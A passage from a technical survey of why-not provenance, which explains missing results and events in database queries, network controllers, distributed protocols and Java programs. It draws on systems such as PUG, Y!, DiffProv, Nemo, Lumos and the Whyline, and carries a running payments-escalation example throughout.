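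The list of failed derivations grows in the same way in published examples. *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2020) uses the example of an Airbnb analyst investigating a complaint that no shared rooms were available in Seattle's Queen Anne area on 9 November 2016. His query for the listings available there that day returns no shared rooms. A sample of the data has six listings and four availability entries. Combining its 6 listing numbers, 6 names, 3 property types, 5 neighbourhoods and 4 prices gives 2,160 failed derivations, and the full dataset gives about 15 trillion. Most of the 2,160 pair one listing's number with another listing's name. By my count, only eight describe a shared room that exists in Queen Anne, since the sample has two such rooms and each could have had any of the four prices.

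### Computing only what the question needs

Köhler and colleagues' procedure builds the whole game before it explains anything. In the example of the train journey from Seattle to New York, the rule has three variables and the table has four cities, so the whole game contains 64 derivations. The question concerns only four of them, one for each city where the traveller might change.

*Efficiently Computing Provenance Graphs for Queries with Negation* (Lee, Köhler and colleagues, 2016) describes the method behind PUG (Provenance Unification through Graphs), a system that avoids most of this work. PUG would handle the question about p3 as follows.

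1. PUG puts the values named in the question into the rules, so that it considers only derivations about p3. It also works out which outcomes matter. Since p3's escalation is missing, only failed derivations do.
2. It rewrites each rule as a "firing rule", which records the values used in a derivation and whether each condition held.
3. It discards any piece that has no connection to the fact in the question. This matters when rules build on the results of other rules.
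4. It turns the records into a graph, in which a failed derivation is linked only to the conditions that failed.

For p3, the records from the second step would include these:

```
p3, Cole, 30,000:  row yes,  registered no,   over 10,000 yes,  not muted yes
p3, Acme, 30,000:  row no,   registered yes,  over 10,000 yes,  not muted yes
```

PUG translates all of this into ordinary database queries, so it can run on top of existing database software.

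To compare running times, Lee and colleagues measured how long it takes just to list the combinations of values that the full game needs. They had no complete implementation of the older method, so these times are lower bounds. They used pairs of co-authors from a database of computer science publications and limited each run to 10 minutes.

| Variables in the rule | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
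|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 seconds | 0.17 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 0.29 seconds | 286 seconds | over 10 minutes |
| 4 | 56 seconds | over 10 minutes | over 10 minutes |

The escalation rule has three variables (payment, vendor and amount), the same number as the middle row. For rules with more than ten variables, the listing did not finish even on the smallest dataset.

PUG's running time for why questions grew roughly in proportion to the data, even for rules with more than ten variables. Its time for why-not questions grew with the square of the data because the explanations grew at that rate. Lee and colleagues tested why-not questions only on two of the simpler queries, and wrote that those with many variables would need aggressive summarisation. PUG saves work by ignoring derivations that are irrelevant to the question, which helps less when the question is broad. With 1,000 payments,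 PUG has to consider a million of the billion candidate derivations for a question about p3 alone, but all of them for the question of why the system escalated nothing.

### Where the candidate values come from

The closed-world assumption keeps these lists finite, but their length and content depend on which values the program may try. The tables in the payments example contain twelve values: four payment numbers, four vendors and four amounts. If any value could go anywhere, p3 would have 144 candidates instead of 16, including one with 4,000 as the vendor and "Birch" as the amount. Lee and colleagues therefore let the user choose a set of values for each column, which must include every value recorded there. By default, PUG uses the recorded values.

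With this default, facts unrelated to the question can change the explanation. Suppose the company pays 700 to a new vendor, Esk. There are now five vendors and five amounts, so p3 has 25 candidates. The extra candidates only make the list longer, but missing data can do more harm. Suppose instead that the clerk never entered p3, and the reviewer learns of the payment from a bank statement. She adds p3 to the permitted payment numbers and asks why the system did not escalate it. Cole and 30,000 no longer occur in the tables, so she gets nine candidates from the three remaining vendors and three remaining amounts. All nine are correct failed derivations, but none describes the payment on the bank statement.

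Explanations of results that do exist have the same weakness. Suppose any manager can mute a vendor by filing a request. An explanation of why the system escalated a payment would include the fact that no manager in the database had muted the vendor. It would leave out that a request from a manager outside the database would also have stopped the escalation. Köhler and colleagues point out this effect with a small abstract example.

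The user can avoid this by fixing the sets in advance, for example by taking the managers from the staff list. The explanation then stays the same when unrelated facts change, but it may be much longer. If every whole number from 1 to 100,000 were a permitted amount, p3 would have 400,000 candidates.

Fixing the values does not help when the doubt is about a fact, such as whether Cole is unregistered or the register is out of date. For such cases, the 2018 version of PUG has a third state, undetermined, besides true and false. Lee and colleagues use it for questions about how changing the data could produce a result. The resulting graph represents a set of graphs, one for each way of settling the undetermined facts. A reviewer who distrusts the register could mark Cole's registration as undetermined and see that p3's escalation depends on it.

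### Summaries drawn from a sample

One way to avoid a long list is to return a single failed derivation, or part of one, as the network system of Wu and colleagues does. Bob would then learn, for example, that listing 8403 was not available at $130 on the day in question. Lee and colleagues note that his manager is unlikely to accept this as an explanation, since the room may have been available at another price, and other shared rooms may have been available. They instead propose a summary made of patterns, which are derivations with placeholders for some of the values. In Bob's case, one pattern would cover every shared room in a Queen Anne apartment, at any price, and show that the listings exist but were not available that day.

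Since nobody can generate 15 trillion derivations in order to summarise them, the method works from a sample:

1. It draws random values for each variable separately and combines them into candidate derivations. It then removes those that belong to results that do exist. Missing results usually far outnumber existing ones, so most candidates survive, and the method draws enough extra ones to be almost certain (99.9%, for instance) of having the required number left.
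2. It checks which conditions hold for each remaining candidate.
3. It compares candidates in pairs, using only pairs in which the same conditions fail. Where the two have the same value, it keeps the value, and where they differ, it puts a placeholder.
4. It estimates how much of the full list each pattern covers from the share of the sample that it matches.
5. It looks for the best set of up to *k* patterns, where the user chooses *k*.

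The score of a set of patterns is the harmonic mean of its completeness, *c*, and its informativeness, *i*, given by 2*ci*/(*c* + *i*). It is low if either quantity is low. Completeness is the share of the failed derivations that the patterns cover. Informativeness is the share of the positions the question leaves open that a pattern fills with a definite value, averaged over the patterns. A pattern made only of placeholders covers many derivations but scores zero because its informativeness is zero. A single derivation is fully informative but also scores low because it covers almost none of the failures.

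Lee and colleagues tested the method on data that included about 16 million driving licence records. Without sampling, no why-not summary finished within 30 minutes, even for a table of 1,000 rows. With sampling, they could summarise the largest table, and in other tests they handled questions with up to about 10<sup>80</sup> failed derivations. Sampling changed the quality scores by at most about 2%. For why-not questions, they compared the smaller samples with the largest one, of 10,000 derivations, because they could not compute the full list, so the small error shows only that small and large samples agree. Ten patterns covered about 75% of the failed derivations for most queries, compared with 100% of the successful ones for why questions.

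They also compared the method with Artemis, the data-based system of Herschel and Hernández, on a question that came with Artemis. The method was about 100 times faster on the two smallest datasets, and Artemis ran out of time on the others. Artemis's top explanation had placeholders in every position that the question left open, while the method's summary included a pattern with a definite value that covered about half of the failed derivations.

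Coverage is a doubtful goal, though, when most of the derivations are artificial. Of the 16 candidates for p3, only the one with the real payment fails on registration alone, so it forms its own pattern. That pattern is fully informative but covers only 1/16 of the list, so it scores 0.12. The pattern "p3 to Acme, for any amount over 10,000 in the tables, has no payment row" fills one of the two open positions and covers 2/16, so it scores 0.20. A summary with room for one pattern would therefore show only that p3 did not go to Acme. With 1,000 payments, the useful candidates might not even be scored. Only one candidate in a million uses a real payment row, so about one in a hundred samples of 10,000 candidates would include one.

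Lee and colleagues report that the pattern about shared rooms in apartments matches about 12.8% of the derivations in the full Airbnb data, which is puzzling. In their small sample it matches eight of 2,160, or 0.4%. By the same counting, the share should be even smaller in the full data, where far more combinations mix details from different listings.

A program given the constraint that each payment has one vendor and one amount could drop the artificial candidates, leaving one candidate for p3 and four for the whole question. PUG's value sets cannot express this constraint, because the user chooses them one column at a time. Lee and colleagues list using such constraints as future work.

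The 2020 method also counts a combination of values as a derivation only if it satisfies the rule's comparisons, such as "over 10,000". For payment p1, the 9,200 to Acme, this would halve the list to eight candidates but remove the real payment. The remaining eight all fail because p1 did not go to the candidate's vendor for the candidate's amount, and the list would omit the actual reason, that 9,200 is too low.

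### Explaining by category

ten Cate and colleagues shorten explanations without listing derivations at all. Their explanation for a missing tuple consists of one category for each of its columns. The categories must include the missing tuple's values, and no actual answer may fall within them. For example, a retailer's query lists which products each store has in stock, and a user asks why a certain headset is missing for a certain store. If the headset is a Bluetooth headset, the store is in San Francisco, and no store there stocks any Bluetooth headset, then "Bluetooth headsets, stores in San Francisco" is an explanation.

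Several explanations may fit, and the best are the most general, meaning those that no other explanation strictly contains. For example, a user may ask why a query for pairs of cities connected by train with one change does not return Amsterdam and New York. "Dutch city, East Coast city" is an explanation, but "European city, US city" is more general and more informative.

For the payments, the category "payments to unregistered vendors" gives the explanation that the system escalated no payment to an unregistered vendor. This explanation is one sentence long whether there are four payments or a million. In the original example, though, the system escalated nothing, so the broader category "payments" also qualifies, because it includes p3 and no escalated payment. The most general explanation is then that the system escalated no payments, which the reviewer already knows. The method becomes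 useful when the system has escalated some payments. If it had escalated a fifth payment, p5, of 12,000 to Acme, "payments" would no longer qualify, but "payments to unregistered vendors" still would.

So would "payments over 20,000", if it were on the list of categories. The definition compares categories only with the query's answers, not with its conditions, so a category can qualify by coincidence. A reviewer who read that the system escalated no payment over 20,000 might conclude that the rule has an upper limit. The choice of categories is therefore important. People can supply them, for instance by linking the database to an existing classification of the subject, or a program can derive them from the tables.

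The derived categories of ten Cate and colleagues can select rows by comparing their values with constants, and can combine several such selections. In the example with p5, a program could form the category "payments numbered before p5", which would be a most general explanation because it includes all four payments that the system did not escalate. The language for derived categories has no "not", so a program could not form "payments to unregistered vendors" from the list of registered ones, and somebody would have to supply that category.

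## Missing events in networks of machines

The methods so far work on tables that are stored in one place and do not change while a program examines them. In a network, the relevant facts are spread across many machines and change from one second to the next. Wu and colleagues built Y! (pronounced "Why not?") for this setting. It explains a missing event with negative provenance, a graph that shows why each way the event could have occurred did not happen.

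### A web server that receives no requests

Their main example is a small network with a web server, a DNS server, three switches and a connection to the internet. The switches forward packets according to flow entries, which are instructions such as "send web requests down cable 1". When a packet matches no entry, the switch passes it to the controller, a central program that can install a new entry. The administrator notices that the web server has stopped receiving requests.

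She had set up the controller to install two entries on the middle switch, a broad one with low priority for DNS traffic and a narrow one with high priority for web requests. The network works when both are in place. But the broad entry also matches web requests, so if the controller installs it first, the switch sends web requests to the DNS server. Those requests never reach the controller, so it never installs the narrow entry. This could happen if both entries expired during a quiet spell and the next packet was a DNS request.

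Ordinary provenance would not reveal the problem beforehand either, because as long as requests still reach the web server, their provenance contains only the high-priority entry, which is correct.

Wu and colleagues surveyed three mailing lists and found that 67 of the 94 diagnostic posts (71%) began with a missing event like this one. People often guessed when looking for the cause.

### Rules and events on several machines

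In Y!'s model each machine has its own tables, and a rule can use facts on one machine to yield a fact on another, which means that the first machine sends the second a message. Suppose that the payments company runs three machines. The purchasing machine keeps the register of vendors, the payments machine holds a copy of the register and applies the escalation rule, and the reviewer's machine receives the escalations. Two more rules connect them:

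```
registered(V) on the payments machine
    if  registered(V) on the purchasing machine

escalate(P) on the reviewer's machine
    if  escalate(P) on the payments machine
```

Y! describes what happens on such machines with ten types of event, and gives each a negative twin.

| Event | Negative twin |
|---|---|
| A tuple existed on a machine from one time to another | It never existed there during the interval |
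| Someone inserted a base tuple, or deleted it | Nobody inserted it, or nobody deleted it |
| A rule began to support a derived tuple, or ceased to | No rule began to, or none ceased to |
| A tuple appeared on a machine, or disappeared | It never appeared, or never disappeared |
| A machine sent a message, or received one | It never sent it, or never received it |
| A message took a certain time to arrive | A machine sent the message, but it did not arrive during the interval |

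The log contains only positive events. Each entry records the tuple that appeared or vanished, the machine, the time, the rule or sender responsible, and the number of derivations the tuple had by then. Y! infers absences from the gaps between entries.

Systems for ordinary provenance often build the graph while the network runs and look up the relevant part later. A graph of absences would be infinite, because it would need a vertex for every tuple that could exist and did not, and another for every shorter interval within the period of absence. Y! therefore builds only the part it needs when somebody makes a query.

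### Expanding an absence step by step

The central procedure returns the direct causes of a vertex. Y! applies it to the event in the question, then repeats it on each cause until it reaches events with no further cause. When a tuple failed to appear on a machine, the rules determine what to look for next. A base tuple can only come from outside the system, a local derived tuple only from a rule on the same machine, and a remote tuple only from a message. For the 30,000 payment to Cole, the steps would be as follows.

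```
Reviewer's machine: escalate(p3) did not exist, Monday to Friday
 Reviewer's machine: it never appeared
  Reviewer's machine: no message brought it
   Payments machine: it never sent one
    Payments machine: escalate(p3) never appeared
     Payments machine: the escalation rule never yielded it
      Payments machine: registered(Cole) did not exist
       Payments machine: it never appeared
        Payments machine: no message brought it
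         Purchasing machine: it never sent one
          Purchasing machine: registered(Cole) never appeared
           Purchasing machine: nobody inserted it
```

The intervals shift slightly from machine to machine because messages take time to arrive. A message that should have reached the reviewer first thing on Monday might have left the payments machine a little earlier, so Y! extends the sender's interval backwards by the longest delay the recipient would accept. If the payments machine did send an escalation on Tuesday at ten and it got lost, the fourth line splits into three: the machine sent nothing before ten, the message it sent at ten did not arrive, and it sent nothing after that.

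In this example only one machine could have sent each message. In a larger network, Y! has to explain why each possible sender did not send the message, and any machine with a rule that could produce the missing tuple is a possible sender. There are fewer possible senders if Y! is also given the connections between machines, since in a routing protocol, for instance, messages come only from direct neighbours. Wu and colleagues suggest that the content of a message could narrow the possible senders further, though they did not implement this. For example, the internet's separate networks advertise routes to each other using a protocol called BGP, in which each message lists the networks along the route. A missing message whose list starts with network 7 should have come from a router in network 7.

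Limiting the possible senders shortens the explanation but relies on the map of the network being complete. If the map omits a cable, Y! will leave out the machine at the other end, and the graph will not show that anything is missing.

### Choosing one reason out of several

A derivation can fail on several conditions at once, as payment p4 did on both its amount and its muted vendor. Y! includes only one sufficient reason, so repairing that fault may not be enough to produce the missing event, just as repairing a single picky step may not be. Wu and colleagues note that a full list would be better for making the event happen, but they designed Y! for diagnosis and wanted short graphs.

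Y! tries to pick the reason that takes the fewest vertices to explain. For example, it chooses a missing base tuple that nobody inserted over a missing derived tuple whose absence goes back through several machines. The size of an explanation usually can't be determined without building it, so Y! looks a few levels ahead and estimates. But the reason with the smallest explanation may not be the most important one. Suppose an escalation also required a bank check, which was missing because a server had crashed. Y! would report that nobody had registered Cole, because that takes fewer steps to explain, even though the company might most need to know about the crash.

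The choice becomes harder when different conditions fail for different candidates. The rule for p3 had 16 candidates, one for each combination of vendor and amount, and two statements are enough to explain why all of them failed. The payments table has no row that sends p3 to Acme, Birch or Dane, which covers 12 candidates, and Cole is not registered, which covers the other four. A worse division of the candidates would need many more statements, each with its own explanation.

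Finding the best division is at least as hard as set cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every item. Y! therefore uses a simple rule. It repeatedly picks the absence that covers the largest remaining block of candidates. When two blocks are the same size, it explores both for a few steps and keeps the one with the simpler explanation.

### Sound, complete and minimal

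Wu and colleagues require three properties of a graph and report that they have proved all three for theirs.

- It is *sound* if everything in it agrees with what happened in the run. A graph may not explain an absence by a message that no machine sent.
- It is *complete* if it is enough to settle the question, so that the missing event could not have occurred in any run with the same external inputs as the graph.
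- It is *minimal* if no part of it could go without making it unsound or incomplete. Adjacent intervals with the same causes must also be merged. There can be more than one minimal graph for the same absence.

A graph in Y! can be complete without listing every failed derivation, whereas the records in the previous section list them all. The graph for p4 could be complete with only one of the two failures, since either is enough to rule out the escalation. It is also complete only with respect to the rules and the log, so it leaves out anything people could have done outside them.

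### From hundreds of vertices to a few

The raw graphs are correct but hard to read, so Y! shortens them. It drops branches that contradict themselves or that the programmer has already ruled out, for instance by stating that a value never exceeds 4. It merges duplicates, and it does not explain facts that hardly ever change, such as how the cables are connected.

Y! then replaces common patterns with single vertices that the user can expand again. In the example of p3, the three lines on the payments machine that lead from "the register copy did not contain Cole" to "no message brought it" are typical of the long chains that become one step. When an event could only have followed a rare trigger, the raw graph contains a vertex for every stretch of time without the trigger. Y! replaces these with one vertex that lists the few times the trigger occurred.

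The final graph shows that the web server received no web requests between seconds 15 and 185 of the run because the middle switch had no suitable entry. The controller could have installed one only if a web request had reached the switch and matched nothing there. Web requests reached the switch at seconds 81, 82 and 83, but they matched an entry that the controller had installed because of a DNS packet at second 62. The DNS packet is an event that took place, so ordinary provenance can trace it further.

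Wu and colleagues tested Y! on nine questions, seven about missing events and two about events that had occurred. Five concerned small networks with four hosts and three switches, where the faults were the broad entry, a machine that used another machine's address, and a firewall with two permissions swapped. The other four concerned routing faults from the mailing lists, recreated on 4 to 18 simulated routers.

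In one of these, network 2 lost its route to network 7 after somebody added a link between networks 8 and 9, neither of which was on the route. Network 2 had learned the route from network 1, which had learned it from network 3. The new link gave network 3 a shorter route to network 7 through network 8, so network 3 switched to it. But network 3 advertised only its customer routes to network 1, and network 8 was a peer, not a customer, so networks 1 and 2 were left with no route. No machine malfunctioned, and the cause was four networks away from the symptom, so the operator of network 2 would have had little chance of finding it from her own records.

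The nine graphs had between 55 and 386 vertices before any shortening. Dropping branches removed about half of the vertices, and merging patterns brought the graphs down to between 4 and 24. The slowest answer took 0.33 seconds. When Wu and colleagues moved the client from two hops to six hops from the server, the raw graph for the web server grew from 250 to 386 vertices, but the final graph stayed at 16.

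The researchers introduced every fault themselves, so they knew what it was in each case. The tests show that Y! found the right chain of causes, but not how much faster an operator would have found the fault with the graph than without it. The researchers had no experience running Y! on a large network in daily use.

### What it costs, and where it stops

Y! has to record events continuously because nobody knows in advance which absence will need explaining. Wu and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown on two controllers. On their prototype, the delay at the 95th percentile (which 95% of requests do not exceed) rose by 29%, from 48.4 to 62.6 milliseconds, and requests handled per second fell by 14%. On Trema, a much faster controller, where they added the recording by hand to one program, the average delay rose by 1.6% and requests handled per second fell by 8.9%.

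"Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance" estimates that a one-terabyte disk could easily hold the last 36 hours of records for a network of 400 switches that each handle 45 packets a second. In a data centre whose 400 switches each carry a gigabit a second, simple recording would produce about 30 gigabytes a second and fill the same disk in just over half a minute. Filters and compression would help, but some information would be lost. Once Y! has deleted old entries to make space, it cannot find the cause of a fault that began before the cut-off.

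The explanations also depend on having rules. Few real controllers are written as rules, so the team wrote a translator for part of Pyretic, a language for network programs, and a description of how a BGP network chooses and advertises its routes. For BGP, Y! replays the routers' messages through this description and explains what happens in that replay, so the explanation may be wrong if a real router behaves differently. If only some networks take part, an explanation ends at the first vertex in a network that does not. Even with perfect rules and a full log, the operator still has to recognise that the broad entry was a mistake.

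### Comparing a failure with a success

The reader of even a short graph still has to find the cause in it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Differences* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016), which presents a method called differential provenance, compares this to asking why a bus arrived five minutes late. A full explanation would list when the bus reached and left every stop, but the passenger wants to know that it got stuck in traffic at stop G. A comparison with yesterday's punctual bus would show this directly. Yesterday's bus is the reference event, a similar event that turned out as it should.

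Reference events are often available. Of 64 diagnostic posts on the outages mailing list in late 2014, 45 mentioned one, such as a second server that still worked or a time when the faulty server had worked. In ten of those cases, the reference event was in someone else's network, where the operator might not have had access to the records. The remaining 35 cases make up slightly more than half of the 64 posts.

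In one example, an operator wants requests from an untrusted range of addresses to go to a server with a security device. She enters too narrow a range, so requests from 4.3.2.1 go to the right server but requests from 4.3.3.1 go to the wrong one. The provenance graph has 201 vertices for the misdirected request and 156 for the correct one. Comparing the two graphs directly gives 278 differences, more than the number of vertices in either graph, because the requests took different paths after the faulty entry and so every later step differs too.

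Chen and colleagues wrote an algorithm, DiffProv, that looks for the earliest difference and then works out what would have followed without it:

1. It finds the outside event that set off each graph, here the arrival of each request, by following at every step the condition that came true last.
2. It works out which values in the reference graph depend on the reference event, and by what formula, so that it can compute the equivalent values for the faulty event.
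3. It goes up both graphs from these starting points until a fact in the reference graph has no equivalent in the faulty one.
4. It works out which base facts would have produced the missing fact in the way the reference graph shows, and notes the change.
5. It applies the change to a copy of the system, replays what followed, and returns to step 3 until the two graphs are equivalent.

DiffProv's answer is a list of changes to facts that the operator controls, such as settings. It cannot change other facts, such as the packets that arrive from outside.

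In six test scenarios, four in networks and two in a data-processing system, DiffProv returned one change for each fault, while direct comparisons returned between 74 and 306 vertices. Chen and colleagues also emulated Stanford University's network, with 757,000 forwarding entries. One faulty entry dropped all packets to a certain range of addresses, and they added 20 unrelated faults as a distraction. Using a packet that had reached a neighbouring range as the reference, DiffProv identified the entry responsible. In ten other trials with randomly chosen reference events, DiffProv failed each time and reported why the reference was unsuitable.

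In all these tests, the faulty event is something that happened, such as a request arriving at the wrong server or a packet being dropped. DiffProv's graphs have no vertices for absences, so it can explain why a packet never reached its destination only by starting from the point where a switch dropped it. To apply DiffProv to the payments, the reviewer would need an event recording what happened to p3, for instance that the company paid it without review, and a payment that the system did escalate, such as 12,000 to Acme. DiffProv would find that Acme's escalation used Acme's registration, look for Cole's registration, and return "add Cole to the register".

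It would fail on payment p1, the 9,200 to Acme, because the amount comes from outside and the operator cannot change it, unless the limit of 10,000 were stored as a setting the operator could change. The original example has no reference event because the system escalated nothing. Chen and colleagues warn that a change may make the faulty event behave like the reference when the operator wanted something else, as the reviewer might in the case of Cole.

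### Treating the program as data

Y! and DiffProv can trace an absence to a setting or an input, but they take the program's rules as given. *Automated Network Repair with Meta Provenance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2015) represents the program itself as tuples, one for each condition, constant and operator in its rules. A second set of rules describes how programs written in the same language run. The provenance of a result then includes the parts of the program that produced it, and the explanation of an absence can include a constant that should be different.

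In one example, an operator adds a backup web server behind switch 3. To direct web requests to it, she copies the rule for switch 2 but forgets to change the 2 to a 3, so the backup server receives nothing. Y! would explain that switch 3 has no entry for web requests. With the program stored as data, the system can also find that the copied rule would have produced the entry if its constant had been 3.

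A program can be changed in infinitely many ways, so the prototype ranks changes using studies of which mistakes programmers commonly make, and tries the highest-ranked first. For example, changing a number by one ranks well above writing a new rule. The prototype then replays recorded traffic through each repaired program and discards repairs that cause problems elsewhere. The table shows five of the more than 80 candidates it generated in the example.

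| Repair | Result on recorded traffic |
|---|---|
| In the copied rule, change "switch 2" to "switch 3" | Kept |
| In the copied rule, change "switch 2" to "any switch but 2" | Discarded, because the main web server receives nothing |
| In the original rule, change "switch 2" to "switch 3" | Kept |
| In the rule that diverts some requests at switch 1, delete the condition "switch 1" | Kept |
| In another rule for switch 2, change the switch and the type of traffic | Discarded, because the DNS server receives nothing |

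The operator sees the simplest surviving repair first, which here is the one most people would have chosen. But the fourth repair also survived, and it lets a rule meant for one switch apply to every switch. The test compared only packet counts at the DNS server and the main web server, using past traffic. Rewritten database queries have the same weakness. The study covers a single scenario in a simulator, so it shows that the idea can work but not how often.

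### Which past inputs explain an output

Many components of real systems aren't available as rules, and some aren't available as source code either. *Debugging Distributed Systems with Why-Across-Time Provenance* (Whittaker, Teodoropol and colleagues, 2018) explains the behaviour of such a component from its inputs. In its example, Ava removes Bob from her friends on a social network and then posts an insult about him. The two requests go to different servers. Bob's server has received the post but not the removal, so Bob sees the insult. An investigator wants to know why the removal had no effect on what Bob saw.

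One approach treats a component as a machine that receives inputs in order and gives an output for each. The explanation of an output is a selection of earlier inputs that is enough to produce it, remains enough whichever of the other earlier inputs are added back, and contains no unnecessary inputs. Suppose someone sets *a*, then *b*, then *c* to true and asks for the value of "(*a* and not *b*) or *c*", which is true. Setting *a* alone would also give true, but adding back the setting of *b* would make the value false, so *a* does not explain the output. Setting *c* explains it because the value stays true whichever other settings are added back.

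This definition covers only some absences. Suppose the payments machine receives requests to register vendors, mute vendors and make payments, and somebody asks it whether p2 qualifies for escalation. The output is "no", and the explanation is the request that muted Birch, because the output stays "no" whatever other inputs are added to that request. The output for p3 is also "no", but nobody ever asked to register Cole, so no selection of the machine's past inputs would have made it "yes". The smallest sufficient selection is therefore empty.

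The method of Whittaker and colleagues finds what removed or blocked a result, but it gives no explanation when a necessary step never happened. Its explanation for the contents of a folder in Amazon's S3 storage service includes the deletion of files that used to be there. But when a request to Redis, a widely used database, asks for a value that nobody ever stored, the explanation is empty.

Why-across-time provenance lets a developer write down the explanation without analysing the component's code. Redis has more than 50,000 lines of code, but the explanation for reading a value is the last request that set it. Whittaker and colleagues wrote such specifications for 20 operations in four systems and found 17 of them simple. A specification is wrong if a bug makes the component depart from its documented behaviour, and the definition excludes components that make random choices.

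### Protocols that lack a step

Comparing runs works best when the program contains faulty code. *Fixed It For You* (Oldenburg, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) calls such faults errors of commission. It distinguishes them from errors of omission, where there is no faulty line to find because the programmer left out something the protocol needed.

In one example, a client sends data to a main server, which confirms receipt before copying the data to backup servers. If the main server crashes before making the copies, the data are lost even though the client received a confirmation. Comparing a failed run with a successful one shows that the copying messages never arrived, which suggests sending them again. But however many times the server resends them, some pattern of losses can still prevent the copying. The fault is that the server confirms too early, and comparing runs cannot reveal this because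 the server does the same in successful runs.

Their program, Nemo, therefore uses a written specification of the protocol's purpose, in the form "if A, then C". Here A means that the client has a confirmation, and C means that the data are stored on some other server that has not crashed. Nemo examines the provenance of C in a successful run and adds the conditions that led to C as conditions for A. In the example it proposes changes to four lines, after which the client counts a request as successful only when the servers have confirmed that they stored the data. The corresponding repair for the payments would hold back each payment until somebody had reviewed it, rather than send escalations more reliably.

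Oldenburg and colleagues sorted 52 real faults from large distributed systems by whether Nemo could help.

| Kind of fault | Number | Help from Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages arrive in the wrong order | 9 | Can propose a repair |
| A message arrives too early or late for a step on the receiving machine | 14 | Can propose a repair |
| Two steps on one machine happen in the wrong order | 1 | Can propose a repair |
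| A machine responds to an event by changing its state wrongly or not at all | 11 | Can point to the place |
| Wrong setting | 1 | Can point to the place |
| Wrong reaction to an error | 5 | None |
| Other mistakes in concept or code | 11 | Depends on the case |

The 24 faults in the first three rows are errors of omission in which the program failed to make one step wait for another. They make up nearly half the set, but the set already excluded faults that would have been hard to reproduce with the team's tools, and "can propose a repair" is a judgement from the fault reports. Oldenburg and colleagues built six faulty protocols, three with timing errors, and Nemo's proposals repaired those three. The experiments ran in a simulator that recorded every fact, and somebody had written each specification in the protocol's own language. The team chose these ideal conditions deliberately, to find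 out how far the approach could go.

### Recording after the fault appears

Y! has high overhead because it records before anyone has a question, whereas Lumos, a recent system for live software, starts recording only afterwards. According to *Wherefore Art Thou?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developers today mostly rely on log messages added to the code beforehand, which often lack the values needed to diagnose a particular fault. Recording everything slows a live system too much, and tools that reconstruct a failure offline may reproduce the symptom without the original cause.

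Tracing tools that sample at random usually record about 1% of traces. The Lumos paper estimates that if the evidence for a fault is spread over four traces, a tool sampling each at that rate would capture all four only once in 100 million occurrences of the fault.

Lumos analyses the source code in advance and builds a graph of which values could depend on which others. When a fault occurs, the developer identifies where in the code it appeared. Lumos follows the graph back from there for a limited number of steps and modifies the running program to record the values it finds. When the fault occurs again, the developer reads the recorded values, chooses the next place to investigate, and repeats the process.

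Chen and colleagues tested it on two complicated faults in the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores files as blocks spread over many machines. One was an absence, in which the system failed to make the extra copies that protect some blocks against disk failures. The developer started from a list of blocks to copy that was shorter than it should have been. The recorded values showed that the program had room for one more transfer but the next block needed two copies, so the program subtracted 2 from 1 and rejected the block because the result was negative.

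This revealed that the code confused the number of blocks with the number of copies. The developer then asked why there was room for only one transfer, and found a counter on another machine that several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) might have changed at the same moment. Lumos records approximate times, so it could show that this was possible but not that it had happened.

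Across the two faults, Lumos reduced the number of requests the system could handle by about 10% while recording, and needed no more than five occurrences to find the causes. Chen and colleagues reintroduced both faults and followed the steps in the original bug reports, so a developer without those reports might need more occurrences.

Lumos has no counterpart to Y!'s negative events. The developer has to express the absence as a wrong value, such as a list that is too short, and know the code well enough to find that value. She also needs the fault to happen again. If the reviewer learned on Friday that nobody had escalated p3, Lumos could record the next payment to Cole but would have no record of the values the system used for p3.

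## Steps that never ran in programs and workflows

Before Lumos can help, the developer has to connect the missing step to a value in the code. Programmers are bad at this kind of diagnosis. In studies that Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output*, programmers' first guesses about which code had caused a problem were wrong almost 90% of the time. Ko and Myers therefore built the Whyline, a debugging tool that lets a programmer choose a question about what the program did or did not show, then finds the relevant code for them.

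The missing thing is now an action. A program consists of instructions, and the question is why one of them did not run.

### Asking a program why it did nothing

The first Whyline worked in Alice, an environment where people build animated 3D worlds by dragging blocks of code into place. Before designing it, Ko and Myers watched people program in Alice. *Designing the Whyline* reports that 68% of the programmers' questions about failures were about why something did not happen.

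In the Whyline user study, a participant called Ellen was writing a Pac-Man game. She expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he stayed the same size. She pressed a button marked "why" and used a series of menus to pick "why didn't", then Pac, then the resizing instruction. The Whyline drew a timeline showing that a condition had blocked the instruction because Pac had already eaten the big dot. Ellen remembered that the ghost stops chasing Pac after that, so the program was doing what she had written. Without the timeline, she might have searched for an error that did not exist.

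The later version, for programs written in Java, has to build its questions from code of any kind:

1. It records the program as it runs, including assignments, comparisons, calls from one part of the code to another, and mouse clicks. It also saves code that the program referred to but never loaded, since an instruction that did not run may be in there.
2. It finds every instruction that can produce output, such as drawing a rectangle or printing a line of text. From each one it works backwards through the code to the variables and methods (named blocks of code) that could affect that output.
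3. The programmer moves a slider to the moment she wants to ask about and clicks on something on the screen. The Whyline lists questions about it, for example why a line is black, or why a button's "hidden" setting did not change after that moment.
4. If the thing never appeared, there is nothing to click on. For this case, the Whyline offers a question about each type of window that the program could have opened.

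The menus leave out parts of the program that the programmer's own code neither defines nor mentions, and parts that affect only another kind of output. They also don't offer questions about exact numbers, such as why *x* was not 6.08. The program's text therefore limits which absences a user can ask about, as the permitted values do in PUG. Alice users had asked only about code that might plausibly have run, so the restriction probably matters little.

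To explain why an instruction did not run, the Whyline first checks whether it ran, because programmers often misjudge what they saw. If it did not run, there are seven possible reasons.

| Did the method containing the instruction start? | Reason the instruction did not run |
|---|---|
| No | No known code calls the method |
| No | Some code calls the method, but that code did not run |
| Yes | An error made the program jump past the instruction |
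| Yes | An error ended the method early |
| Yes | The program stopped first |
| Yes | A condition came out the wrong way |
| Yes | The program never reached the condition |

When the reason is that some earlier instruction did not run either, the Whyline repeats the analysis on that instruction. Suppose the company had written its escalation rule as a program:

```
if the vendor is registered
    if the amount is over 10,000
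        if the vendor is not muted
            escalate the payment
```

The escalation did not run for payment p4, the 4,000 to the muted vendor Dane, because the amount was too low for the program to reach the test for muting. Like a picky step, this explanation gives only the first failure, but here the programmer fixed the order of the checks, so it describes what happened in the run.

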